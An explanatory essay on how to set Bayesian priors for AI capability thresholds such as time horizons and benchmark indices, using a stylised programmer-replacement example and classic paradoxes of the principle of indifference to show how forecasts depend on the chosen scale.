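# Choosing priors over AI capability thresholds when no scale is natural

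## What it means to put a prior on a capability threshold

A capability threshold is the point on some measure of AI systems at which they first have a stated capability. People who forecast AI progress or write safety rules for it often have to guess where that point lies before any system has reached it. A software company might ask how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace the company's programmers. An AI that can finish only ten-minute tasks could not replace them, and one that can finish any five-year project probably could, but little evidence narrows that range because nobody has yet seen such a replacement. The forecaster therefore starts with a prior, a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before considering the evidence at hand.

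*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates the time horizon an AI would need to be a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a stated success rate, here 80%. Eli Lifland's middle estimate was ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Their starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. At 2,000 working hours per year, the figure they used, Jurkovic's threshold was 1,000 times as long as that and Lifland's was 80,000 times as long.

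### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A prior includes more than a middle estimate. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years, which leaves a 10% chance that the threshold is below one month and a 10% chance that it is above 1,200 years. Jurkovic's ran from 16 to 4,000 hours. The cumulative probability at a given value is the chance that the threshold is at or below that value, and the median is the value where this chance reaches 50%. Both forecasters used a lognormal curve (a bell curve over the logarithm of the quantity), so the interval determines the rest of the curve. For example, the chance that a one-year horizon would be enough is about 27% on Lifland's curve and 83% on Jurkovic's.

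A density is the rate at which cumulative probability increases per hour, per year, or per whatever unit the forecaster uses. Let T be the 80% time horizon, in working hours, at which an AI can replace a company's programmers. Suppose a forecaster is sure that T lies between 100 hours (two and a half weeks) and 10,000 hours (five years), and spreads belief evenly over those hours. The density is then 1/9,900 per hour. The chance that T is at most 1,000 hours is this density times the 900 hours between 100 and 1,000, which is 900/9,900, or about 9%.

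Now suppose an AI with a horizon of exactly 1,000 hours comes out, the company tries to run on it without programmers, and the trial fails. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence under each possible value of the unknown. If T is above 1,000 hours, failure was certain. If T is lower, the AI was good enough, but a trial can go wrong for other reasons; say it would do so one time in five. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the forecaster's distribution after the evidence:

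P(T ≤ 1,000 given failure) = (0.09 × 0.2) / (0.09 × 0.2 + 0.91 × 1) ≈ 0.02

A colleague who started at 50% would be at 17% after the same trial. Both estimates have fallen, but their odds still differ by a factor of ten.

With enough data, a disagreement over priors stops mattering. The research institute Epoch AI estimates each AI model's general capability from its benchmark scores. Its *Methodology* describes a flat prior for every model, between −50 and 50 on a raw scale. The scores supply the likelihood, and the published figure is the posterior mean with a 90% interval. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so the estimate depends mostly on the scores. There is no comparable data for a threshold that no model has crossed, so an estimate of that threshold depends much more on the prior.

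Forecasters of capability thresholds seldom write down a likelihood. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his median for the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In November the same group came closer to a formal Bayesian update. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) kept only the simulated futures from their model that matched an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how much AI was already speeding up AI progress. Discarding the runs that disagree with the evidence is a way of applying Bayes' rule by sampling. In the remaining runs, the median arrival date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. But even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up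 that large in November 2026. Such an unexpected result is also a reason to doubt the model, and the group went on to ask where the model had gone wrong.

### A threshold is not a future score

Forecasts of this kind contain two unknowns that are easy to confuse: what a future model will score on a test, and what score marks the start of the capability. Lifland and Jurkovic separated them in a second method. They first fitted an S-shaped curve to past high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and forecast that AI would reach a score of 1.5 in 2026. They did not treat 1.5 as the threshold for a superhuman coder, because they expected the first models with that score to lack several abilities the job requires, such as handling very large codebases and working without automatic feedback. They estimated separately how long each of these would take to develop.

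Running a test gives a model's score, but a capability threshold can stay unknown however many scores are collected. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capability index. The models' positions on the index are known, but they show only that the threshold is higher, if the index has one for this sort of work at all.

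To forecast when a capability will arrive, a forecaster needs to estimate both the threshold T and S, the best score any model will have by a given date. The chance that the capability exists by then is P(S ≥ T). In the simplified case, with the flat prior and no trial yet, if next year's best horizon is equally likely to be 1,000 or 3,000 hours, the chance that AI will have crossed the threshold is the average of 9% and 29%, or about 19%. This calculation assumes that S and T are independent, but they may not be. If developers train heavily on tasks that resemble the test, measured horizons can rise without a matching rise in skill, which also raises the threshold on that scale.

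Thresholds and benchmark scores also have different bounds. A benchmark score normally stops at 100%, so a prior on it has to fit under that ceiling. (RE-Bench has no known ceiling, so Lifland and Jurkovic had to put a distribution on the ceiling itself, centred on 2.0.) A threshold may lie below the level models have already reached, or so far above it that they never get there. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wondered whether full automation of coding would require an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to that milestone. A careful prior therefore puts some probability on "already passed" and some on "never on this measure", and spreads only the rest along the scale. With 10% on "never", the cumulative probability levels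 off at 90% however far the scale runs. The simplified case leaves out both possibilities to keep the arithmetic short.

Where a prior places its probability has practical consequences. At a steady doubling time of 4.5 months (Lifland and Jurkovic's median), the gap between their two middle estimates amounts to a little over two years. Safety rules often take effect when AI reaches a stated capability, and AI may turn out to have reached it already. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research; *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as judging that the company appears to have crossed it. This is hard for outsiders to check, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rated most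 informative. The prior also affects how often evaluators need to test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours at 23% in March and 46% in October. At that pace, an evaluator who thinks a dangerous threshold lies just above the current level needs to test more often than every seven months.

### Measures and changes of scale

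A scale, or parametrisation, is the numerical variable in which a quantity is expressed. Forecasters of AI capabilities use at least seven.

| Measure | What it is | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The share of a fixed set of test problems that a model solves | 0 to 100% |
| Log-odds of the score | The logarithm of the solved share divided by the unsolved share | Unlimited both ways; a score of 50% is 0 |
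| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | A single capability number for each model, which Epoch AI fits to its scores on many benchmarks | No natural end; Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80% | Above 0, no upper limit |
| Effective compute | Training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms | Above 0, no upper limit |
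| Coding uplift | The factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers | 1 means no speed-up |
| Calendar time | The date on which a capability arrives | Any date, or never |

A threshold has no meaning until the forecaster specifies its measure. Lifland's ten-year threshold applied to an extension of METR's test suite, timed METR's way. It was based on a much shorter threshold of six months for real work tasks, timed by the best humans with strong incentives. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves, so an ECI threshold has meaning only in comparison with other models. An uplift threshold needs a stated baseline. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6. That 1.8-fold speed-up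 is relative to working with Opus 4.6, not to working without AI.

Measurements may also become unreliable before models reach the threshold. Until the autumn of 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and nine tenths of Jurkovic's prior lay above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take humans far longer.

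Moving a prior from one scale to another takes a rule. A monotone transformation is a change of scale that keeps the order of all values but may stretch or shrink the gaps between them; going from hours to the logarithm of hours is one. Each small slice of the old scale holds a certain amount of probability, and that probability has to fit into the matching slice of the new scale. Where the new slice is narrower, the density must be higher. In symbols, if x is the old variable and y the new one,

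p(y) = p(x) |dx/dy|

where the bars discard the minus sign that appears if y falls as x rises, as when hours per task become tasks per hour. For the simplified case, with x in hours and y = log₁₀ x:

p(x) = 1/9,900, the same at every x from 100 to 10,000;
p(y) = (x ln 10)/9,900, which is 0.023 at 100 hours and 2.3 at 10,000 hours.

The prior that was flat in hours is a hundred times denser at the top of the logarithmic scale than at the bottom, but the forecaster's beliefs have not changed. The chance that T is at most 1,000 hours is still 9%, because an event's probability does not depend on the units used to describe it. The median is still 5,050 hours, and the other percentiles also stay the same. The average does depend on the scale. Averaging in hours gives 5,050 hours, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 3,850 hours.

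A flat prior stays flat only under a linear change of scale, such as converting hours to minutes or Epoch AI's raw capability numbers to ECI points. Converting a prior from one measure to another also requires a known relationship between them, and for many pairs of measures nobody has one. METR (2026) cautions that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Converting horizons into a research speed-up would require data on how long people spend prompting, waiting for and checking the AI. A forecaster who converts a threshold from horizon to uplift therefore also has to put a prior on the relationship between the two.

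Even where the link is exact, saying that a belief is "spread evenly" doesn't fully describe it unless the scale is given. The chance that T is at most 1,000 hours is 9% if the belief is spread evenly over hours, but 50% if it is spread evenly over the logarithm of hours.

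## The principle of indifference and its dependence on the scale

The principle of indifference gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. It looks like the modest choice for a forecaster who does not know where a threshold lies. The forecaster can apply it by spreading belief evenly over hours, which gives 9%, or over the logarithm of hours, which gives 50%. This conflict is an old problem for the principle.

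### The principle and the case for it

Gottfried Leibniz wrote in 1678 that equally possible cases have the same probability, and he believed that metaphysics could prove it (Van Fraassen 1989, *Indifference*). Pierre-Simon Laplace later defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided the cases are equally possible, by which he meant cases "whose existence we are equally uncertain of" (translation quoted in Norton 2008, *Ignorance and Indifference*). John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name and its best-known wording in 1921. He held that if we know of no reason to ascribe one of several alternatives to a thing rather than another, the alternatives are equally probable relative to that knowledge (cited in Shackel 2007, *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*).

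The principle of indifference assigns probabilities relative to what you know. If somebody bends a coin and does not tell you which way, you should give heads 50%, although the coin almost certainly favours one side. Your probability will change if you later learn which way it is bent, but 50% was not a mistake given what you knew before.

Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, gives a short argument for the principle. Suppose probability measures how much reason a person has to believe something. Anyone with more reason to believe A than B has a reason to prefer A. So a person with no reason to prefer either has equal reason to believe each, and the two probabilities are equal. Huemer considers this close to true by definition, assuming that reasons come in amounts. Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, makes the same case with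 a shuffled pack of cards. If you have equal reason to expect any card, it would make no sense to expect the king of hearts more than the ace of spades.

The principle has also given a correct answer. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines, two needle-lengths apart, would land across one of them. If every angle and every distance from the nearest line is equally likely, the answer is 1/π, or about 32%. Van Fraassen reports that people have since carried out the experiment several times, with results in excellent agreement. He also shows that spreading belief evenly over how far the needle reaches across the floorboards, instead of over its angle, gives 25%. We can reject that answer because it would change if someone turned the lines to run in another direction, and because it disagrees with the experiments. A forecaster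 of capability thresholds has no comparable geometric test or experiment to check a prior against.

### Dividing up the possibilities

The first difficulty with giving every case an equal probability is that the result depends on how the possibilities are divided into cases. This is called partition dependence. Norton retells an example from Keynes in which a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and nothing indicates which. The probability that he is French is one third if each place is a separate case, but one half if the cases are France and the British Isles. The same problem arises with a capability threshold. The probability that it is below 1,000 hours is one half if the only other case is "above 1,000 hours", but one third if the forecaster splits the upper case at 3,000.

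Some ways of dividing up the possibilities are plainly worse than others. Huemer imagines having a playing card in his pocket and asks for the chance that it is the four of clubs. There are 52 cards, so the natural answer is 1/52. Someone could get 1/6 by reasoning that the card is a three, a four or something else, and that a four either is or is not a club, but nobody finds this tempting. The example does not show that a sensible person can always tell the natural division from the contrived one.

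The principle of indifference is harder to apply to continuous quantities, because several ways of dividing them can look equally natural. Van Fraassen describes a factory that makes iron cubes with sides of at most 2 cm. Spreading belief evenly over side length gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is at most 1 cm. Cubes that size or smaller have faces of at most 1 cm², out of a possible 4 cm², so spreading belief evenly over area gives 1/4. Their volume is at most 1 cm³, out of a possible 8 cm³, so spreading belief evenly over volume gives 1/8. The three answers conflict even though they describe the same cubes. Knowing whether the factory cuts bars to length or pours measured amounts of metal would help in choosing between them, but the principle was supposed to supply an answer when such information is missing.

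Two older puzzles work in a similar way. Joseph Bertrand asked in 1888 how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one spreads belief evenly over the chord's angle, its distance from the centre or the position of its midpoint. Shackel rejects the midpoint version because it gives the set of all diameters zero probability, but two answers remain. Richard von Mises asked about a glass holding 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The chance that at least half of it is water is 50% if one spreads belief evenly over the share of water, 10% over the ratio of wine to water and 90% over the ratio of water to wine.

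Switching to logarithms solves the cube puzzle. A log-uniform prior gives equal probability to equal ratios, so the range from 1 to 2 gets as much as the range from 2 to 4. For cubes with sides between 1 and 3 cm, Van Fraassen finds a 63% chance that the side is below 2 cm, whether he works with lengths or with areas. The answers agree because squaring a length doubles its logarithm, and the doubling cancels out of the probability. But the prior still gives inconsistent answers for the wine and water puzzle, with 27% when applied to the share of water and 50% when applied to the ratio. The same inconsistency can arise with a benchmark. Suppose a capability begins at some score between 10% and 90%. The chance that it begins at 50% or higher is 27% under a log-uniform prior on the score, and 50% under a log-uniform prior on the ratio of failed to solved problems.

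### One threshold on three scales

The case of the company and its programmers is simplified, but it shows how much a forecast depends on the scale. As before, the forecaster knows only that T, the 80% time horizon needed to replace the programmers, lies between 100 and 10,000 hours. Suppose also that the best current model has a horizon of 100 hours, and that the best available horizon doubles every four months.

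The forecaster might spread belief evenly over several scales, including hours, the logarithm of hours, and tasks per hour. If a task takes a skilled person 1,000 hours, the person completes 0.001 such tasks per hour. Anyone who thinks about reliability in effect uses this same scale. If an AI makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate while it works, an 80% horizon of T hours means about 0.22/T such mistakes per hour, so halving the rate of mistakes doubles the horizon.

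Shackel states the continuous version of the principle in a way that shows where the scale enters. The principle cannot be applied to a continuous range until someone supplies a measure, a rule for the size of each part of the range. Equal sizes then get equal probability:

P(T ≤ t) = m(100, t) / m(100, 10,000)

If all we know is that a threshold lies between 100 and 10,000 hours, the principle of indifference gives a probability of m(100, t)/m(100, 10,000) that it lies below t hours, where m(a, b) is the size of the stretch from a to b hours. That size is b − a on the scale of hours, log b − log a on the logarithmic scale, and 1/a − 1/b on the scale of tasks per hour. For t = 1,000, the probability is 900/9,900 (about 0.09) on the scale of hours, 1/2 on the logarithmic scale, and 0.009/0.0099 (about 0.91) on the scale of tasks per hour.

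| Belief spread evenly over | Chance that T is at most 1,000 hours | Median of T | Time until the frontier reaches the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 9% | 5,050 hours | 23 months |
| Logarithm of hours | 50% | 1,000 hours | 13 months |
| Tasks per hour | 91% | 198 hours | 4 months |

The frontier doubles about every four months, so it takes about 27 months to go from 100 to 10,000 hours. Because the pace is steady, spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of hours also spreads it evenly over those months, with a 15% chance that the frontier crosses the threshold in each doubling. An even spread over hours puts just over half the probability in the final doubling, from 5,000 to 10,000 hours. An even spread over tasks per hour puts just over half in the first doubling, from 100 to 200 hours. If two forecasters both say they have no idea where the threshold is, the one who uses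 hours therefore expects the company to need its programmers for about two more years, while the one who uses tasks per hour expects it to be able to replace them by the spring.

### Why waiting does not repair the prior

The choice of scale still matters after the frontier has advanced without reaching the threshold. Suppose that after 13 months the frontier reaches 1,000 hours and AI still cannot replace the programmers, and assume for simplicity that we know this with certainty. The likelihood of that evidence is 0 for every T up to 1,000 hours and 1 for every T above it. Bayes' rule therefore removes the part of the prior at or below 1,000 hours and scales up the rest by a constant factor, leaving its shape unchanged.

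The chance that T is below 2,000 hours, and hence that AI will cross the threshold during the next doubling, is now 11% for the forecaster who spread belief evenly over hours, 30% for the one who used logarithms and 56% for the one who used tasks per hour. The odds that T is between 1,000 and 2,000 hours rather than between 2,000 and 4,000 are 1 to 2 if belief is even over hours, 1 to 1 if it is even over their logarithm and 2 to 1 if it is even over tasks per hour. The 13 months did not change any of these odds.

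The forecasts for the next doubling start at 1%, 15% and 51% and draw closer together as time passes, because the assumed ceiling of 10,000 hours leaves less and less room for disagreement. If the forecasters had assumed a ceiling of 100,000 hours, their chances of a crossing between 1,000 and 2,000 hours would again be 1%, 15% and 51%. Real forecasters, including Eli Lifland, have even less of a ceiling to rely on.

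More trials at the same horizon do not help much either. If a good enough AI fails its trial one time in five, as in the earlier version of the example, three independent failures cut the weight of the values below 1,000 hours, relative to those above, to less than a hundredth of what it was. But they do not change the relative weights of the values above 1,000 hours.

The wait provides a little evidence about the priors themselves. A threshold above 1,000 hours had a probability of 91% under the prior that was even over hours, 50% under the logarithmic prior and 9% under the prior that was even over tasks per hour. A forecaster who initially gave the three priors equal probability should now give them 61%, 33% and 6% respectively. This is substantial evidence against the tasks-per-hour prior, but it favours hours over their logarithm by less than 2 to 1, and the test can't be repeated for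 the same job because there will be no second threshold.

The choice of scale matters less when estimating a frequency, because its effect shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose the unknown is c, the share of a certain kind of task that an AI completes, and the forecaster can give the AI as many tasks as needed. The forecaster could spread belief evenly over c, or over c², the chance of completing two tasks in a row. Before any data, the expected success rate is 50% on the first scale and 67% on the second. After 7 successes in 10 tasks, the estimates are 67% and 69%. After 700 in 1,000, both are 70%.

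The data overwhelm the prior in this case because their likelihood has a narrow peak. A success rate of 60% or 80% would make 700 successes in 1,000 extremely improbable, so nearly all of the posterior lies close to 70%, and both priors are practically flat over such a short range. The likelihood of "not yet crossed" is the same for every threshold above the frontier, so the posterior there has the same shape as the prior.

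Even learning from observed frequencies requires a suitable prior. Huemer considers a process with two possible outcomes, A and B, and two ways of being indifferent about it. Neither is obviously unreasonable, but they give different predictions after A has come up 98 times in a row. Someone who treats every underlying chance of A as equally likely should expect another A with a probability of 99%, by Laplace's rule of succession, which gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n trials. Someone who treats every sequence of As and Bs as equally likely should still say 50%, as if tossing a fair coin, however many As come up.

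### The argument against the principle, and four replies

In terms of the stylised threshold, the case against the principle rests on four premises:

1. Possibilities that a forecaster has no reason to tell apart have equal probability.
2. The forecaster has no reason to favour any band of hours over another of the same width.
3. The forecaster has no reason to favour any band of tasks per hour over another of the same width.
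4. "At most 1,000 hours per task" and "at least one task per 1,000 hours" are the same claim, and a claim has only one probability for a given person at a given time.

The principle gives the claim a probability of 9% if we are indifferent over hours and 91% if we are indifferent over tasks per hour. Since the claim is the same, we must give up either the principle or at least one of these indifference assumptions. Van Fraassen gives up the principle, and most philosophers seem to agree. *Principles of Indifference* (Eva 2019) describes it as widely rejected because of such paradoxes, but adds that some have tried to save it with imprecise probabilities, which replace the single distribution with a set of distributions. The replies below try to keep at least part of the principle.

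#### Use the variable that explains the others

Huemer keeps the principle but restricts where it applies. In his example, Sue takes between one and two hours to drive 100 miles, so her average speed is between 50 and 100 miles per hour. The chance that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if belief is spread evenly over the duration and 2/3 if it is spread evenly over the speed. Speed is inversely proportional to duration here, just as tasks per hour is to hours per task. Huemer's answer is 2/3, because Sue's speed caused the duration of the trip. His general rule is to spread belief evenly at the most basic level of explanation, which means over causes before effects and over parts before wholes.

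This is the most useful of the replies to a forecaster, since it turns a question about scales into one about causes, which evidence can help to answer. But hours per task does not cause tasks per hour, or the reverse. They are two descriptions of one fact, so the forecaster has to look for something behind them. Perhaps T is where it is because programming jobs contain stretches of work that nobody can split up, and an AI must be able to handle the longest of them. An even spread over the length of that longest stretch is an even spread over hours, and gives 9%. Or perhaps T depends on how many serious mistakes per hour the company can put up with. An even spread over that rate is an even spread over tasks per hour, and gives 91%. Both explanations are reasonable and both may be partly true. (The steady doubling of horizons is no argument for logarithms under Huemer's rule, because it explains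 when AI will reach the threshold and not why the threshold is where it is.)

Huemer acknowledges that his rule leaves some cases open, and that people often do not know what the most basic level is. He suggests using the most basic level one knows of and revising one's beliefs if one discovers a deeper one. Smithson (2017), in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, doubts that this is enough, and notes that it is not obvious how the rule would apply even to the cube factory. His main objection is that one must still decide how to divide up the possibilities at the deepest level. One can list the hypothesis that a process has a stable chance of producing A, but also the hypothesis that it has this chance up to the present and none afterwards. The observations so far fit both equally well, so what one should expect next depends on which hypotheses one lists and how much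 probability one gives each.

#### Blame the judgement of symmetry

Roger White argued in 2010 that the paradox is no objection to the principle, because the claims of symmetry lead to a contradiction before any probabilities are assigned. His argument also applies to the threshold. The range from 100 to 10,000 hours divides into eleven bands of 900 hours each. If the evidence is symmetric over hours, it supports "100 to 1,000" exactly as well as "1,000 to 1,900". If it is symmetric over the logarithm of hours, it supports "100 to 1,000" exactly as well as "1,000 to 10,000". Together these imply that the evidence supports "1,000 to 1,900" exactly as well as "1,000 to 10,000", which is absurd because the second range contains the first and nine more bands of the same width. So at least one of the claims of symmetry must be false, whether or not the principle is true.

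White's chain of reasoning depends on what "no reason to favour" means. A forecaster might be unable to say whether a threshold below 1,000 hours is more or less likely than rain next Tuesday in an unfamiliar city. Raising the limit to 1,100 hours would not settle the comparison, even though a threshold below 1,100 hours is certainly at least as likely as one below 1,000. When two claims are this hard to compare, a forecaster can have no reason to favour either without having equal reason for both, and White's steps no longer follow from one another. He can reply that he means exactly balanced evidence, but that is much rarer than not knowing what to think, so the principle would apply to far fewer cases. *Impermissive Bayesianism*, an essay on whether a body of evidence permits only one rational set of beliefs, also concludes that White's defence fails.

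Even if White is right, the forecaster knows only that the evidence cannot be symmetric over both hours and their logarithm. It may well be symmetric over neither. White's argument protects the principle of indifference but gives the forecaster no way to choose among 9%, 50% and 91%.

#### Call the question underspecified

Bertrand thought that his question about chords was badly posed. In 1994 Louis Marinoff developed this into a defence of the principle. He argued that "choose a chord at random" could refer to many different procedures, and that the principle gives one consistent answer once somebody names the procedure. Van Fraassen had already objected to this kind of defence on the grounds that the principle adds nothing if the question has to specify what to treat as equally likely.

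Shackel rejects Marinoff's defence for a related reason. A question can be clear and still leave something unknown. Asking how to get to the riverside is one question, even if there are several routes. Bertrand asked for the chance of a long chord given random choice in general, and not knowing how the chord is chosen is the sort of ignorance that the principle was meant to handle. Shackel also finds that E. T. Jaynes's attempt to derive a single answer from the symmetries of the problem replaces Bertrand's question with a narrower one. He concluded in 2007 that the paradox still refuted the principle.

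Marinoff's defence is weaker for a capability threshold than for chords. Tossing straws onto a circle and spinning a pointer are different procedures, and they produce long chords at different rates. But nobody draws capability thresholds at random. There is one company with one set of programmers, and an AI with a horizon of 1,000 hours either can replace them or cannot. The principle of indifference still gives three answers to this question, even though it is about as specific as a forecasting question gets.

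Being indifferent between the scales themselves does not solve the problem, because the average depends on which scales are included. Averaging 9%, 50% and 91% gives 50%. The square root of hours is also a scale, and an even spread over it gives 24%, so including it lowers the average to 44%. There is no limit to the number of scales one could add. Shackel calls indifference between scales meta-indifference and argues that it also fails.

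His position has since softened. His 2024 book, also titled *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, ends with a solution in which a more general principle about evidence limits when indifference applies. This limit could allow indifference for cards and dice while excluding Bertrand's chords. If it also excludes capability thresholds, a forecaster will need another source for the prior.

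#### Deny that ignorance is a probability

The unstated assumption so far is that someone who knows nothing about T should have a probability distribution over it. Norton denies this. He thinks the principle of indifference is close to a platitude, and that the contradictions come from requiring the resulting degrees of belief to be probabilities, which have to add up. In his account, a person in complete ignorance has the same degree of belief in every claim that could be either true or false, and in every part of such a claim, so "French", "Irish" and "British or Irish" all get the same degree.

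Norton changes the wine and water puzzle to show that a hidden preference for one description cannot justify the probabilities. In his version, the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water does too. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" leaves the problem unchanged, so any reason to be indifferent about one ratio applies equally to the other. An even spread over either ratio breaks this symmetry because it is uneven over the other.

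The stylised threshold has the same form. T runs from 0.1 to 10 whether it is measured in thousands of hours per task or in tasks per thousand hours. This is why 9% and 91% add up to 100%, and why a prior that treats both descriptions alike has to give 50% to "at most 1,000 hours". The log-uniform prior and an equal mixture of the other two priors both do so, but they differ at other values. The chance that T is at most 2,000 hours is 65% under the log-uniform prior and 58% under the mixture. The log-uniform prior's halfway point also depends on the limits, and would be about 3,200 hours with a ceiling of 100,000 hours. Requiring more symmetries to settle such disagreements can rule out every prior. Norton proves that no probability distribution for a quantity known only to lie between 0 and 1 can respect all the equally good ways to relabel its values.

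Norton's ignorant forecaster avoids contradiction because "T is at most 1,000 hours" gets the same degree of belief on every scale, as does "T is more than 1,000 hours". But these degrees of belief carry little information. An evaluator deciding whether to test for a dangerous capability every month or every year needs to know how much more likely a crossing is in a year than in a month. In complete ignorance, a crossing within a month and a crossing within a year get the same degree of belief, so the evaluator has no basis for choosing a schedule.

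Few forecasters are completely ignorant about a capability threshold. They know roughly how long programming projects last, how AI systems tend to fail on long tasks and what current models can do. Norton allows that a person who is only partly ignorant can properly assign equal probabilities if they know enough to identify the right way to divide up the possibilities. For a capability threshold, that knowledge has to come from facts about the job and AI systems.

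## Choosing the scale on which to state the threshold

A forecaster can use what they know about the job and about AI systems to choose between scales. But they can spread belief evenly only over a scale that defines distances between its points, and some scales only rank them.

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, we can also compare differences between values, but the zero is arbitrary. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples make sense, as they do for lengths and durations.

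On an ordinal scale, a forecaster can give a threshold a 30% chance of lying between GPT-4 and GPT-5 but cannot spread that 30% evenly over the gap. Giving an equal share to every model released in between would make the prior depend on release schedules, since a company can release one large upgrade or a hundred small ones. An interval scale is enough for a flat prior, but a log-uniform prior needs a ratio scale. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a log-uniform prior between 130 and 150 gives a 52% chance that the threshold is below 140. If Epoch AI subtracted 125 from every model's score, without any change to the models themselves, the same rule would give 68%.

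### What fixes the size of a unit

The table lists the main candidate scales. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of a text, measured before developers train the model further for particular kinds of work.

| Scale | One unit | What fixes its size |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | One percentage point of the test's problems | The authors' choice of problems |
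| Log-odds of the score | A 2.7-fold rise in the odds of success | The same choice of problems |
| ECI | A twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | The assumed curve that links capability to scores |
| Time horizon | One hour of skilled human work | A clock, and the choice of people to time |
| Effective compute | One operation with the algorithms of a reference year | A count of operations and an estimate of algorithmic progress |
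| Pretraining loss | A fixed fall in the average prediction error | The text, and the way a model splits it into pieces |

Scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are equally spaced on the log-odds scale. If every problem on a test responds equally sharply to ability, one such step multiplies the odds of success on every problem by the same factor. Chess ratings use the same idea, and they work well because being good at chess is almost the same as winning games, whereas being good at a job is much less like solving test problems.

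Epoch AI builds the ECI by assuming that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

It then finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. The S-shaped logistic curve σ is the assumed link function, which converts the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty into a chance of success. With α at 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 50% is level with it, and one that scores 88% is two units above it.

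The link function sets these distances. With the logistic curve, going from 88% to 98% is almost twice as big a step in capability as going from 27% to 50%, but with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, it is less than half as big. The choice of link function also changes priors. Suppose a capability begins somewhere between the levels that earn 50% and 98% on a benchmark, and a forecaster spreads belief evenly over C in that range. The chance that it begins by the 88% level is 51% with the logistic curve and 79% with the straight line. Epoch AI found that the two fitted its data about equally well.

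More data could help to choose between these two curves. Chess ratings, for example, switched to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the earlier curve implied. But the psychometrician Frederic Lord pointed out in 1975 that even a perfect fit leaves the distances open. Let C* = e^C and D* = e^D, and rewrite the formula to match:

σ(α(C − D)) = 1/(1 + (D*/C*)^α)

Every predicted score is the same as before, so no set of scores can favour C over C*. The same holds for any other monotone transformation, as long as the curve changes with it. If the modeller insists on a logistic curve in C − D, only the zero and the unit remain open, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) note in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, where they set both by convention. The ECI is an interval scale in this sense, but only because the curve is assumed to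 be logistic.

A modeller can also drop the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve, and require only that each benchmark's scores rise with capability. Mokken scaling, a method from psychological and social research, does roughly this. The weaker assumption is enough only to rank the models by capability.

Claims about the pace of progress also depend on the link function. thezvi summarises METR's finding that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The finding compares gains on the ECI, so a different link function could give a different multiple.

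### How time horizon gets its unit

Time horizon takes its unit from outside the tests, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, identifies as the key idea of METR's well-known graph. METR (2026) lets each model try each task several times, usually eight, and fits the formula

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes skilled humans, h is the model's 50% time horizon and α is a slope for each model. When t equals h, log h − log t is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The chance reaches 80% when α(log h − log t) equals ln 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/α). That is a quarter of h if α is 1, and half of h if α is 2.

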